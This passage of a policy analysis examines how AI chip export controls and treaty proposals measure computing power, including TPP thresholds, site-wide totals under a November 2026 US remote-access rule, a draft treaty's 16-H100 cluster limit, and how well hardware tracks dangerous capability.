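| H800 to Ascend 910C, prefill | About 1.3 | About 1.05 | 1.2 |
| H800 to Ascend 910C, decode | About 1.3 | About 1.05 | 1.2 |

TPP ranks the chips correctly in all four comparisons, but it always overstates the faster chip's lead. The decode comparison slightly favours the H800, because DeepSeek ran that chip with a larger batch of requests, which raises total output. In these results, the 910C reaches about 85 percent of the H800's speed. That is much better than DeepSeek's researchers had estimated (60 percent of an H100's speed), perhaps because Huawei's engineers wrote software specially for their own system.

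TPP is a poor predictor of how fast the H20 runs memory-limited decode. The chip would rank last by TPP, with less than a fifth of the 910C's, but deployment reports cited in *Think Before You Grid-Search* found that it handles this work about as fast as flagship chips.

### Benchmark scores as a legal measure

A government could set its threshold in tokens per second on a benchmark, instead of operations or gigabytes per second. The benchmark score would reflect arithmetic, memory, links and delays together, in the proportions that a real program needs. A manufacturer designing a chip like the H20 could not stay below a threshold for decode speed by cutting arithmetic throughput, because decode uses little of it.

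However, benchmark scores also depend on software. The H100 and H800 have the same TPP and memory bandwidth, but the H100 has faster links. Yet in results collected by Huawei's engineers, the H800 was about 25 percent faster in prefill and 7 percent faster in decode. DeepSeek had tuned its own software for the H800, while the H100 figures came from SGLang, a widely used open-source program. The H800's prefill figure may also reflect an almost ideal division of work. If BIS had relied on these scores, it would have rated the H800 above the H100, even though the H800 is a reduced version of that chip.

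Differences between chips with different designs can be even harder to interpret. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) compares an A100 with a rack of Groq chips. The A100's software processed all the tokens of a prompt in one pass, but the Groq rack's software ran the model once for every token. The Groq rack's result for prompt processing (prefill) therefore reflects the software as much as the chips.

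No program runs on all hardware, which would be a problem for a rule requiring every exporter to use the same software. *LLM Inference Bench* (Chitty-Venkata, Raskar and colleagues, 2024) lists five programs for running language models and eight types of hardware. The two most widely supported programs each ran on six of the eight. Nvidia's program ran only on the three Nvidia products.

Companies normally tune their software to get the highest benchmark score they can. If a high score meant that a chip needed a licence, exporters would have a reason to submit a slow program and release a faster one after the sale. The laboratory would need engineers who could optimise the software themselves, and even they could not rule out later improvements. The maximum on a data sheet is less realistic, but it doesn't change when somebody writes better code.

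Officials would then have to choose the task. The H100 would score far above the H20 on a prefill test but below it on a decode test with long conversations. Officials could run several tests and use the highest result, much as TPP uses the number format with the highest score. That would catch chips that are good at only one stage. But officials would need new tests as developers adopted new kinds of model, and each change of tests could move a chip across the threshold.

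A benchmark also measures a complete system. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) tests an H100 and an H200 from the same Nvidia generation, but the machines have different main processors, and the chips have different power ratings and peak arithmetic speeds. The paper therefore presents its results as a comparison of systems, not as a measurement of the effect of faster memory.

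This problem is growing because operators increasingly run prefill and decode on different hardware. Nvidia combines Rubin GPUs with Groq chips, and Amazon uses Cerebras chips for decode. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* argues that evaluators should compare pairs of chip pools, including the connection that carries each conversation's stored data from one pool to the other. An export rule can't easily assess such a pair, because the two kinds of chip may come from different companies and reach the buyer in separate shipments.

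Benchmarks can still help officials choose a threshold, which they then express in simpler quantities. The government similarly used benchmark results in 2006 to set the weights in adjusted peak performance. BIS could also have learned from tests of the H20 that a limit on arithmetic alone barely affected decode speed, but only after Nvidia had built the chip.

Before publishing a rule, officials could use simulation to search for the fastest design that the draft would allow, and then revise the draft. Simulated speeds would be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular chip needs a licence, because the exporter and BIS could disagree about the simulation's assumptions. Specifications don't have this problem, and a company knows its chip's intended TPP and memory bandwidth long before the first one leaves the factory. Del Sozzo and colleagues chose peak specifications partly because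 no AI benchmark covers all the chips released since 2007, and because researchers can't assess each component separately by running real programs.

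## Should a rule count the computing power of a whole site instead?

A threshold for individual chips leaves buyers free to combine many chips that fall below it. A limit on total computing power removes the advantage of doing so, because ten chips with a tenth of an H100's TPP add up to one H100. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips uses a total of 12 million TPP, which equals:

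- 60 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, if the company's claimed speed counts only dense operations;
- 222 B300s;
- 758 H100s;
- about 7,500 chips of just under 1,600 TPP.

To apply a site-wide total, officials need a unit for adding up different chips, a boundary that determines which chips belong together, and a way to count them.

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as 989 trillion FP16 operations per second, or 15,824 TPP. Their draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds up the TPP of individual chips. They chose computing speed because they think it matters more overall than other features, such as high-bandwidth memory.

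Any total in this unit has the same weaknesses as TPP. About 5,070 H20s have the same combined TPP as 758 H100s but eight times the memory bandwidth, so they could generate far more text in long conversations.

The rules and proposals differ most in their boundaries. The table converts each threshold to H100s.

| Rule or proposal | What it adds up | Threshold | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked) | One data centre with fast links | 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second | 50,500 or 101,000 |
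| AI Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | Exports to one country | 790 million TPP | 49,900 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Exports to one recipient in a year, exempt from licensing | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 |
| US remote-access rule (2026) | Computing power for certain foreign companies, at one data centre or several linked ones | 12 million TPP | 758 |
| Draft treaty (2025) | One cluster | 253,184 TPP or 1,280 GB of memory | 16 |

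### Operations per second without a number format

President Biden's 2023 executive order covered machines in a single data centre, joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second, that could together perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. It did not name a number format, so how many chips are needed to reach that threshold depends on which format an operator assumes.

| Chip | Format | Trillion operations per second | Chips needed |
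|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | FP16 | 989 | 101,000 |
| H100 | FP8 | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| B300 | FP8 | 4,500 | 22,200 |
| B300 | FP4 | 13,500 | 7,400 |

The order referred to a cluster's theoretical maximum, which suggests using the fastest number format. But then the threshold would cover smaller clusters whenever a manufacturer added a shorter format, even if nobody used it for training. TPP reduces this problem by multiplying throughput by the format's bit length.

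The order's minimum link speed excluded few serious AI clusters. The network between DeepSeek's servers carried 400 gigabits per second per chip, four times the minimum. The requirement that all the machines be in one data centre was easier to avoid, because a company could put half its chips in another building. But the order only required reports, so companies had less reason to avoid it than they would a licensing rule.

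### National quotas

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set its limits mainly by country. Most countries that were neither close US allies nor under an arms embargo each had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security also announced a public dashboard for these allocations.

A national quota is fairly easy to administer because BIS can add up the exports it licenses without knowing which chips share a network. But the total measures deliveries rather than working chips, so it omits smuggled chips and doesn't fall when a data centre retires old chips. A quota also counts 50,000 chips in one data centre the same as 50,000 spread among universities and hospitals, though only the first group could easily train a very large model.

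The exemption for small orders could have undermined the national quota. Each recipient could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the quota. Thirty recipients could therefore import more in one year than the quota allowed in three. BIS would have had to check whether the recipients were really separate companies.

The rule used another total for large shipments to 18 places, including the United States, Japan and Taiwan. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, some buyers had to certify that they would not transfer the chips elsewhere or offer cloud access to them. If a shipment exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certification before the first export.

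### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it would have needed a licence to import. BIS concluded in 2009 that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

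The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to certain foreign companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China. BIS issued the rule, but *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

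The threshold applies to the computing power these companies receive, so the data centre's total computing power doesn't matter. Under this provision, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without a licence, while a much smaller centre would need a licence to rent 800 to the same company.

It is less clear whether officials should count several customers' computing power separately or together. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to computing power for "companies", while the Bureau of Industry and Security refers in its introduction to access for "an entity". If officials count each customer separately, three Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s in the same data centre without crossing the threshold. If officials add them together, the operator must track all such customers, and one company's order could push another's over the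 threshold.

If a data centre starts supplying more than the threshold to these companies after its chips arrive, its owner or operator may need a licence, even if that owner or operator had no part in the original export. Suppliers also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case.

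#### Linked data centres

The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as networked facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule just by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings.

This definition could cover very large areas. Cloud companies routinely copy data between continents and send work to whichever site has room. If BIS considers such a company's entire network a single linked data centre, the company could supply Chinese customers with at most 758 H100s worldwide. A company with ten isolated sites could supply ten times as many.

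The definition may also miss sites that are linked by a customer rather than by their operators. For example, a Chinese developer could train one model on 700 H100s rented from each of three unrelated cloud companies, combining the results over the internet every few hours. The operators of the three sites wouldn't balance workloads or replicate data with one another, and they might not know about one another.

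#### Which chips and uses count

A data centre that uses only H20s doesn't need a licence under this rule, but the rule is less clear for one that combines them with chips on BIS's advanced AI list. Suppose a centre rents 500 H100s and 2,000 H20s to a Chinese company. Together they have about 12.6 million TPP, but the H100s alone have 7.9 million. If chips below the chip-level thresholds count towards the total, the centre needs a licence for its H100s. If they don't, a customer can add as many weaker chips as it wants, which is the problem a total should solve. Morrison Foerster's description of the threshold refers to "significant compute" without limiting it to listed chips, which supports counting all chips, but BIS needs to say explicitly whether they count.

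The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems because they "do not pose the same national security threat" as other uses. Without the exemption, a Chinese shopping site could need a licence for its foreign data centre even if it never trained a language model.

But the exemption makes the total harder to check. If a company rents 3,000 H100s to rank videos and 700 to run chatbots, only the 700 pose the risk that BIS describes. The company could switch some of the 3,000 to language models by loading different software. An inspector who counted the chips would see no change, so the operator would have to monitor what the chips were running.

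#### Early comment on the threshold

Public comments are due by 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on two key issues, the threshold and the method for adding up sites. It also suggests that operators consider separating the chips they rent to the affected companies from those they rent to others. This would make compliance easier to demonstrate, but it could leave more chips idle because operators could not shift them freely between customers. The firm also thinks that some of BIS's statements about whether earlier remote access was legal are open to challenge.

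Judging by DeepSeek-V3, the threshold allows substantial training. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, with a combined TPP of about 32 million. At the same efficiency, 758 H800s would complete the reported 2.788 million chip-hours in about five months. Renting 758 H100s for a full year would provide 6.6 million chip-hours, more than twice as many. The rule therefore mainly slows a developer working at one site rather than stopping it, and it leaves room for many smaller projects.

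A lower threshold would slow developers further but affect more ordinary customers. It would also require operators to investigate who owns smaller companies. BIS already expects operators to check for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a dishonest customer can hide it behind a front company, as Huawei did when it ordered chips through Sophgo.

### A treaty limit of 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues want to stop companies and governments from developing artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that would ban very large training runs and monitor chips. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors.

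The limit on chips supports separate limits on training. A developer would need approval for a training run of more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations and could not carry out one of more than 10<sup>24</sup>. If 16 H100s run at half their FP8 peak, they need the following time to reach the ban:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (16 × 1,979 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.5) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years

They reach the lower limit in about a week. At the same efficiency, 758 H100s would reach 10<sup>24</sup> in 15 days, so the American threshold would be far too high for this purpose.

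Scher and colleagues also wanted to avoid affecting hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals owned that many. A lower limit would be harder to enforce, but Scher and colleagues accept that the coalition might later have to reduce the limit to eight.

#### Memory and the network

The treaty also treats any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, as above the limit. The two limits can give very different results:

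| Chip | Most chips allowed by TPP | Most chips allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 |
| H20 | 106 | 13 |
| V100 (32 GB version) | 126 | 40 |

The memory limit is meant to stop developers from spreading a forbidden training run over many small, undeclared sites. In the simplest method of training across sites, each site has to hold a complete copy of the model and the other data that training requires. Limiting each site's memory therefore limits the size of the model, unless the developer splits the model between sites and sends much more data over slow links. The limit also accounts for chips like the H20, whose TPP understates what they can do.

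Under the treaty, chips belong to the same networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

- they are in the same place;
- the servers exchange more than 25 gigabits per second in total;
- they work together on the same task over a network.

Three H100 servers with eight chips each would therefore need monitoring if they were in the same building, even with no cable between them. The bandwidth figure is higher than the speed of internet connections outside data centres, so a home computer would not count as part of a cluster just because it was online.

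This definition closes gaps in the earlier rules. Unlike the 2023 order, it does not require computers to both share a location and be connected by fast links, and it could cover a customer that combines chips rented from unrelated companies. It also includes any chip that someone could set up to train or run AI, even if the chip does not exceed a threshold of its own. But inspectors would have to find out whether distant computers were working together, which may require access to their network traffic or software.

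The draft would bar owners from breaking up a cluster to escape the limit or moving chips between sites to avoid inspectors. Countries would have 120 days to put all their larger clusters in declared facilities and submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had confirmed their destruction, so an owner could not hide a working chip by reporting it as broken.

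#### Limits in other proposals

Other treaty proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, two of which, listed as Miotti and Aguirre, state limits in operations per second. Miotti's would regulate clusters above 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, or about 100 H100s at FP16, and prohibit those above 10<sup>19</sup>, or about 10,000 H100s. Aguirre's limits are ten times as high, at about 1,000 and 100,000 H100s. At FP8, half as many chips would reach each limit.

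These differences reflect both how much AI development each proposal would allow and what inspectors could find. A ban at 100,000 H100s would affect only the largest clusters, which are also the easiest to detect. With a limit of 16 H100s, a government would have to prove that no ordinary office or warehouse held a forbidden cluster.

### Splitting a cluster across sites

A limit on each site restrains training only if sites are hard to combine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that counting by data centre is imprecise because developers can pool chips that are far apart. If splitting a training run among 20 sites raised its cost by 30 percent, for example, a government determined to violate an agreement could easily afford the extra cost.

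The delay depends on how often the sites exchange results. With data parallelism and a model of 10 billion weights, each site has to send about 40 gigabytes per exchange. This takes about 13 seconds at 25 gigabits per second and 53 minutes at 100 megabits per second, a speed many homes have. Exchanging results after every step would be impractical over the slower connection. If each site instead trained alone for ten hours between exchanges, the transfers would add only about 9 percent to the time, though the model might learn less from each step.

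*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that training over 100-megabit links costs about three times as much as training in one place but remains feasible. The extra cost would deter a company with limited money more than a government with a secret military project.

A lower threshold makes splitting harder to hide because the developer needs more sites. To match DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, a developer would need three sites below the American threshold but 128 below the treaty limit. Each additional site needs equipment and maintenance staff, and gives inspectors or informants another chance to discover the project.

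Slow links between sites offer much less protection against companies that want to run a finished model. Each site can run its own copy and answer different users without exchanging data with the others. DeepSeek-V3 fits in the combined memory of two servers with eight H100s each, so a site with 758 H100s could run more than 40 copies. A Chinese company could rent a similar number of H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres and serve about ten times as many users.

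For inference, it would make more sense to add up everything a customer rents, wherever the chips are. This would fit BIS's concern about companies that run models for espionage or weapons research. But competing cloud companies would have to report their customers to a common authority, because no operator knows how much a customer rents elsewhere.

### Chips that nobody has counted

A site's total is only as accurate as the list of chips used to calculate it. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 and its share of the server draw at least 1.25 kilowatts, according to figures from Sastry and colleagues. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.2 million H100s, nearly 1,600 times the number at BIS's November threshold. The true number of chips could be quite different, because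 the estimate may include newer models that draw more power, and it may or may not include power for cooling.

The November rule can do little about such chips once they are inside China, but it can affect future exports. It requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. According to Stan, American companies can still send chips to their own operations there if the exporter files monthly reports. These reports could give BIS a better record of where chips are, though delivery records don't prove that the chips are still there.

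Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty can't rely on monitoring only new chips, because the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, even if those become a small share of the world's supply. They propose that governments search sales records, question data-centre technicians and reward informants. They expect clusters of 100,000 chips to be easy to find and clusters of 10,000 to be fairly easy, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000. They think clusters of fewer than 100 chips, a range that includes their own limit of 16, could be quite difficult to find.

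For this reason, a site total works better alongside a chip-level threshold than in place of one. Officials can apply a chip-level threshold before export. If they later lose track of an H100, the new owner will at least find it harder to get more, because H100s are excluded from ordinary exports.

### Electrical power as a cross-check

Electricity use can help officials check a declared total without relying entirely on the owner's records. At 1.25 kilowatts per H100, excluding cooling, the main thresholds correspond to very different amounts of power:

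- 126 megawatts for the 2023 executive order, counting operations in FP16;
- 62 megawatts for a country's quota under the AI Diffusion Rule;
- slightly less than 1 megawatt for the November 2026 rule;
- 20 kilowatts for the treaty.

A new 126-megawatt load requires a large grid connection or a power station, and its heat may be visible to satellites. One megawatt is easy to overlook inside a large data centre, and 20 kilowatts is about what three home car chargers use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 12.5 megawatts. Power draw is therefore useful for finding sites the size of those in the 2023 order, but not a cluster just above the November or treaty threshold.

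Power measurements are more informative once inspectors know about a site. If an owner declares 1,000 H100s but the computers draw 5 megawatts, the site either has undeclared chips or uses the electricity for something else. To help inspectors tell which, the treaty would encourage owners to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers. Inspectors would also need to measure cooling separately, since it can use more electricity in hot weather even if the number of chips stays the same.

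A low reading proves less than a high one, because the site may have few chips or may have many that are idle or switched off. An owner could leave undeclared chips unplugged during an inspection and start them later, so inspectors would need continuous measurements or a physical count.

Converting power into TPP also requires knowing which chips are present. A site full of old V100s has much less TPP than its power use suggests, while a site full of new chips has more. If Nvidia's chips keep doubling their operations per watt every 1.6 years, a megawatt will provide nearly nine times as much computing power in five years. A legal limit in megawatts would therefore loosen steadily and favour owners who could get the newest chips.

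## Can any hardware figure track dangerous capability?

Even if officials knew exactly which chips a developer had, they would know little about the harm it could do with them. Several steps separate a chip from a harmful act, and something weakens the connection at each one:

1. From chip to cluster: a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them.
2. From cluster to training or inference run: developers get different amounts of useful work out of the same cluster, depending on their software.
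3. From run to model: better algorithms produce a better model from the same number of operations, and a developer who copies an existing model needs fewer.
4. From model to use: the people who misuse a model may not be the people who trained it, especially if anyone can download the weights.

Hardware rules act directly only on the first two steps.

### What a frontier training run needs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10<sup>26</sup> operations as the standard point at which a training run attracts extra scrutiny. Suppose a developer wants to finish such a run in 90 days, and its chips deliver 40 percent of their FP16 peak. (DeepSeek's H800s averaged about 39 percent of theirs when training V3, though partly in FP8.) The number of chips it needs is:

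10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (90 days × 86,400 seconds × 0.4 × peak operations per second)

| Chip | Peak FP16 speed (trillion operations per second) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 989 | 32,500 |
| H20 | 148 | 217,000 |
| V100 | 125 | 257,000 |
| Chip of just under 1,600 TPP | 100 | 322,000 |

The published thresholds require a licence only for the H100 and H200, so a developer could do the same training with chips below the thresholds, but at a much higher cost. According to figures that Adamson and colleagues collected in 2025, a server with eight H200s cost $400,000 to $500,000 and drew up to 10.2 kilowatts, while one with eight H20s cost about $150,000 and drew 4.2 kilowatts. The developer would need nearly seven times as many H20s as H200s, so the servers would cost about $4.1 billion instead of $1.6 to $2.0 billion and draw 114 megawatts instead of 41. Connecting that many chips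 would also probably push utilisation below 40 percent. With only 32,500 H20s, the run would take about 600 days.

A chip threshold raises the cost, power use and engineering effort of training a model. It doesn't limit what the model can do, because a company or government with enough money can train it anyway.

The size of the penalty depends on what the manufacturer removed from the chip. Adamson and colleagues estimate that a training cluster of B30As, the half-size Blackwell chip that Nvidia hoped to sell to China, would cost only about 20 percent more than a B300 cluster with the same total throughput and memory bandwidth. Servers make up 71 percent of the cost of the B300 cluster, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent. For the B30A cluster, which needs twice as many chips, Adamson and colleagues multiply these by 1.1, 2 and 0.8:

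0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 ≈ 1.24

The result is approximate because the prices and specifications came from press reports about an unreleased chip. The energy multiplier is probably too low, because it assumes that the B30A would save as much power as the H20, whose arithmetic speed was cut far more. But doubling the energy multiplier would raise the total only to 1.32. Halving a chip and its price therefore adds little to the cost of a cluster, whereas the H20's buyers pay at least twice as much for the same arithmetic.

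### Evidence that computing power still matters

A language model's prediction error falls along a predictable curve as its developer uses more computing power to train it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives this as the reason computing power has been a reasonable proxy for capability.

The comparison between American and Chinese developers supports the same conclusion. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio of US to Chinese AI computing power at nine to one, and Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts it at about seven to one. Since 2023, American companies have made every model that led Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro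 about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026.

The United States has more hardware than China and better models, but its lead in models is much smaller. Adamson and colleagues assume that the combined computing power of all installed Nvidia chips will grow 2.3-fold in 2026. At that rate, a sevenfold gap equals more than two years of growth, yet Chinese models are well under a year behind. They are sometimes even closer. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that anyone can download. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it ranked third on one independent index. In Moonshot's own tests, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks.

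Official hardware totals may also leave out some of what Chinese developers use. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes the small gap to Nvidia chips smuggled into China, Nvidia chips rented just outside it, and training on the outputs of American models. In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it could not legally import, according to TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026). If that is true, DeepSeek's recent progress is poor evidence of what a developer can do with weaker chips.

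The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the US government and American AI companies are now restricting these methods. If the gap widens over the next year, that would suggest the methods had mattered. But it would be hard to separate the effects of chips and copied outputs, because Chinese developers are losing both at once.

Developers in China describe a shortage of computing power. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Anthropic argues that access to chips and copying from American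 models will decide how close Chinese developers are to American ones in 2028. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains from stricter controls, but Lin, who worked for one of those competitors, described the same shortage.

Chinese factories can't yet make up the difference. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined TPP of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's main bottleneck is HBM, and Epoch expects its chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

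Money may be an equally important limit. *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) describes a survey of 13 listed Chinese companies by the research firm Rhodium Group, which expects their AI infrastructure spending to double in 2026. Revenue from their AI laboratories covers less than 8 percent of that spending. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the survey, thinks financing "will be probably more decisive" than chips in the long run. If so, export controls could still slow Chinese developers by making each operation more expensive. A government seeking this effect should pay more attention to TPP per dollar than to the TPP of any one chip.

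### How developers get more from less hardware

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) analysed benchmark results for more than 5,000 language models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The model size needed to exceed an average score of 35 percent on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. Puri concedes that some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. Smaller models need less hardware to run, but not necessarily less computing to train, since developers can train them on more text.

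If better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given model tenfold, the 90-day run would take 3,250 H100s or 21,700 H20s. For this reason, Sara Hooker, a researcher whom Ansari cites, calls fixed thresholds for training "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Better algorithms also benefit companies with large clusters, so they don't necessarily help smaller rivals catch up. Better algorithms matter more for dangers that depend on reaching a particular level of ability, such as helping a beginner make a pathogen. Once one developer has reached that level, others can reach it later with less hardware.

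Distillation is a more direct shortcut, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets much of its ability without repeating the original training run. It is better for catching up than for leading, because it requires access to a stronger model. Developers can also adapt an existing model to a new purpose, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power of the original training, according to Ansari. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that they can reuse parts of existing models or enlarge one instead of starting again.

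Specialised models can be useful with far less training than general ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order allowed for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Its general threshold was a thousand times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10<sup>23</sup> operations takes 33 H100s or 217 H20s for 90 days, which many universities could afford. Someone who wanted to misuse such a model would still need biological expertise and a laboratory, but a hardware limit could hardly prevent the training without also preventing ordinary research.

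Finally, a developer can spend more computing power when the model runs, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem several times. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. According to *Beyond Training*, existing thresholds on training computing power are silent on inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests counting both:

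capability score = a × log(training operations) + b × log(inference operations)

The constants a and b are weights. If they were equal, a tenfold increase in inference would make up for a tenfold decrease in training. Nobody has established the right weights, and they probably differ between tasks.

This objection is stronger against limits on training than against limits on hardware. A model needs chips to reason for longer, and a chip threshold applies however the owner uses them.

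### "Whack-a-Chip" and what happened next

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) makes one of the best-known arguments that hardware controls don't work. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. The model matched or beat leading open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, on several benchmarks. According to Tencent's documentation, the company trained it on H20s, which it could buy legally at the time.

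Gupta and colleagues examined Tencent's published code to see which chips it could have run on, but did not test any hardware. The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia has supported since 2020, and a method of exchanging data that Nvidia restricts to data-centre products. These features rule out AMD chips, older Nvidia chips and gaming cards. They are consistent with an A100 or H100 as well as an H20, so the claim about the H20 rests on Tencent's own statement. Tencent had reason to name a legal chip, though it had openly named A100s in connection with another model.

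The paper attributes Tencent's success to efficient software and to the H20's 96 gigabytes of memory, which reduce the need to split a model between chips. It also puts the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's. This figure greatly overstates the H20's training speed, since the chip has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP.

The paper gives neither the number of H20s nor the training time, so it doesn't show how many extra chips or how much extra time Tencent needed because the chips were weaker. The model uses 52 billion of its weights for each token, and training takes about six operations per weight. At 40 percent utilisation, a rough estimate is that every trillion tokens would take 680 H20s for 90 days. If Tencent used as much text as DeepSeek did for V3 (14.8 trillion tokens), it would have needed about 10,000 H20s, or 1,500 H100s, over the same period. That run would have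 used less than a twentieth of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Hunyuan-Large is therefore good evidence that a well-funded company could train a strong 2024 model on H20s, but not that it could train the largest models this way.

Later events support only part of the paper's argument. Chinese developers have stayed within about a year of the frontier, as Gupta and colleagues would have expected. In written testimony for a House committee in April 2026, Chan explains that Chinese laboratories concentrate on efficiency partly because they lack computing power and capital. But Chinese developers have also kept looking for better chips. DeepSeek reportedly used banned Blackwell chips, and other companies rented restricted chips abroad. If software could replace hardware as easily as the paper implies, they would have had little reason to do so.

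Gupta and colleagues suggest that the US government set future limits by choosing the uses of AI that most threaten public safety, then training models for those uses on restricted hardware to see how well they perform. Officials would learn more about the danger below a threshold from these tests than from a list of chip specifications, but they would have to repeat the tests as software improved.

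### Which quantity bears on which danger?

For training a frontier model, the most relevant quantity is the total TPP a developer can use together. The November 2026 rule on remote access lets a Chinese company rent up to 758 H100s in a data centre without a licence. Those chips could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in months, but would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A limit on the TPP of each chip affects such a run only indirectly, through cost. Memory bandwidth also matters if training involves generating a lot of text, as it does for reasoning models.

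A company or government that already has a powerful model could also do harm by running many copies of it. Parrack argues that a country with more computing power can run more AI workers across its economy and armed forces, and more AI researchers in parallel. Memory matters more for this use. At one byte per weight, a single copy of Kimi K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes, so it needs 35 H100s or 30 H20s. The two clusters in the training example have the same total TPP, but the 32,500 H100s could hold about 930 copies and the 217,000 H20s about 7,200. Memory bandwidth largely determines how fast the copies can write in long conversations. A limit on each site does little to reduce the total number of copies.

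No hardware quantity helps much against the misuse of small models. Puri simulated disinformation campaigns, fraudulent emails, cloned voices and faked images, using models with fewer than 30 billion weights. Puri set a realistic scale for each campaign from a historical case, such as the automated accounts that spread disinformation about Brexit, then ran each kind of task on a V100 and measured the arithmetic and memory traffic. Ten V100s had enough computing power for the highest estimate for any campaign. They need no export licence, and Puri found them on eBay for thousands of dollars.

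Ten V100s have a combined TPP of about 20,000, little more than a single H100, so even the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s is more than twelve times too high to prevent these campaigns. Puri also measured ordinary work, including predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and training recommendation systems. Each task needed more computing power than any of the simulated campaigns, so a threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the ordinary work.

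The simulation doesn't show that the campaigns would succeed, because Puri assumed that the small models were good enough. Studies that Puri cites provide some support for that assumption. They found that a model with 7 billion weights was more politically persuasive than a human control group, and that people could identify faked images only about 60 percent of the time. Puri's work covers only digital harms, so it doesn't settle how much hardware a biological attack would require.

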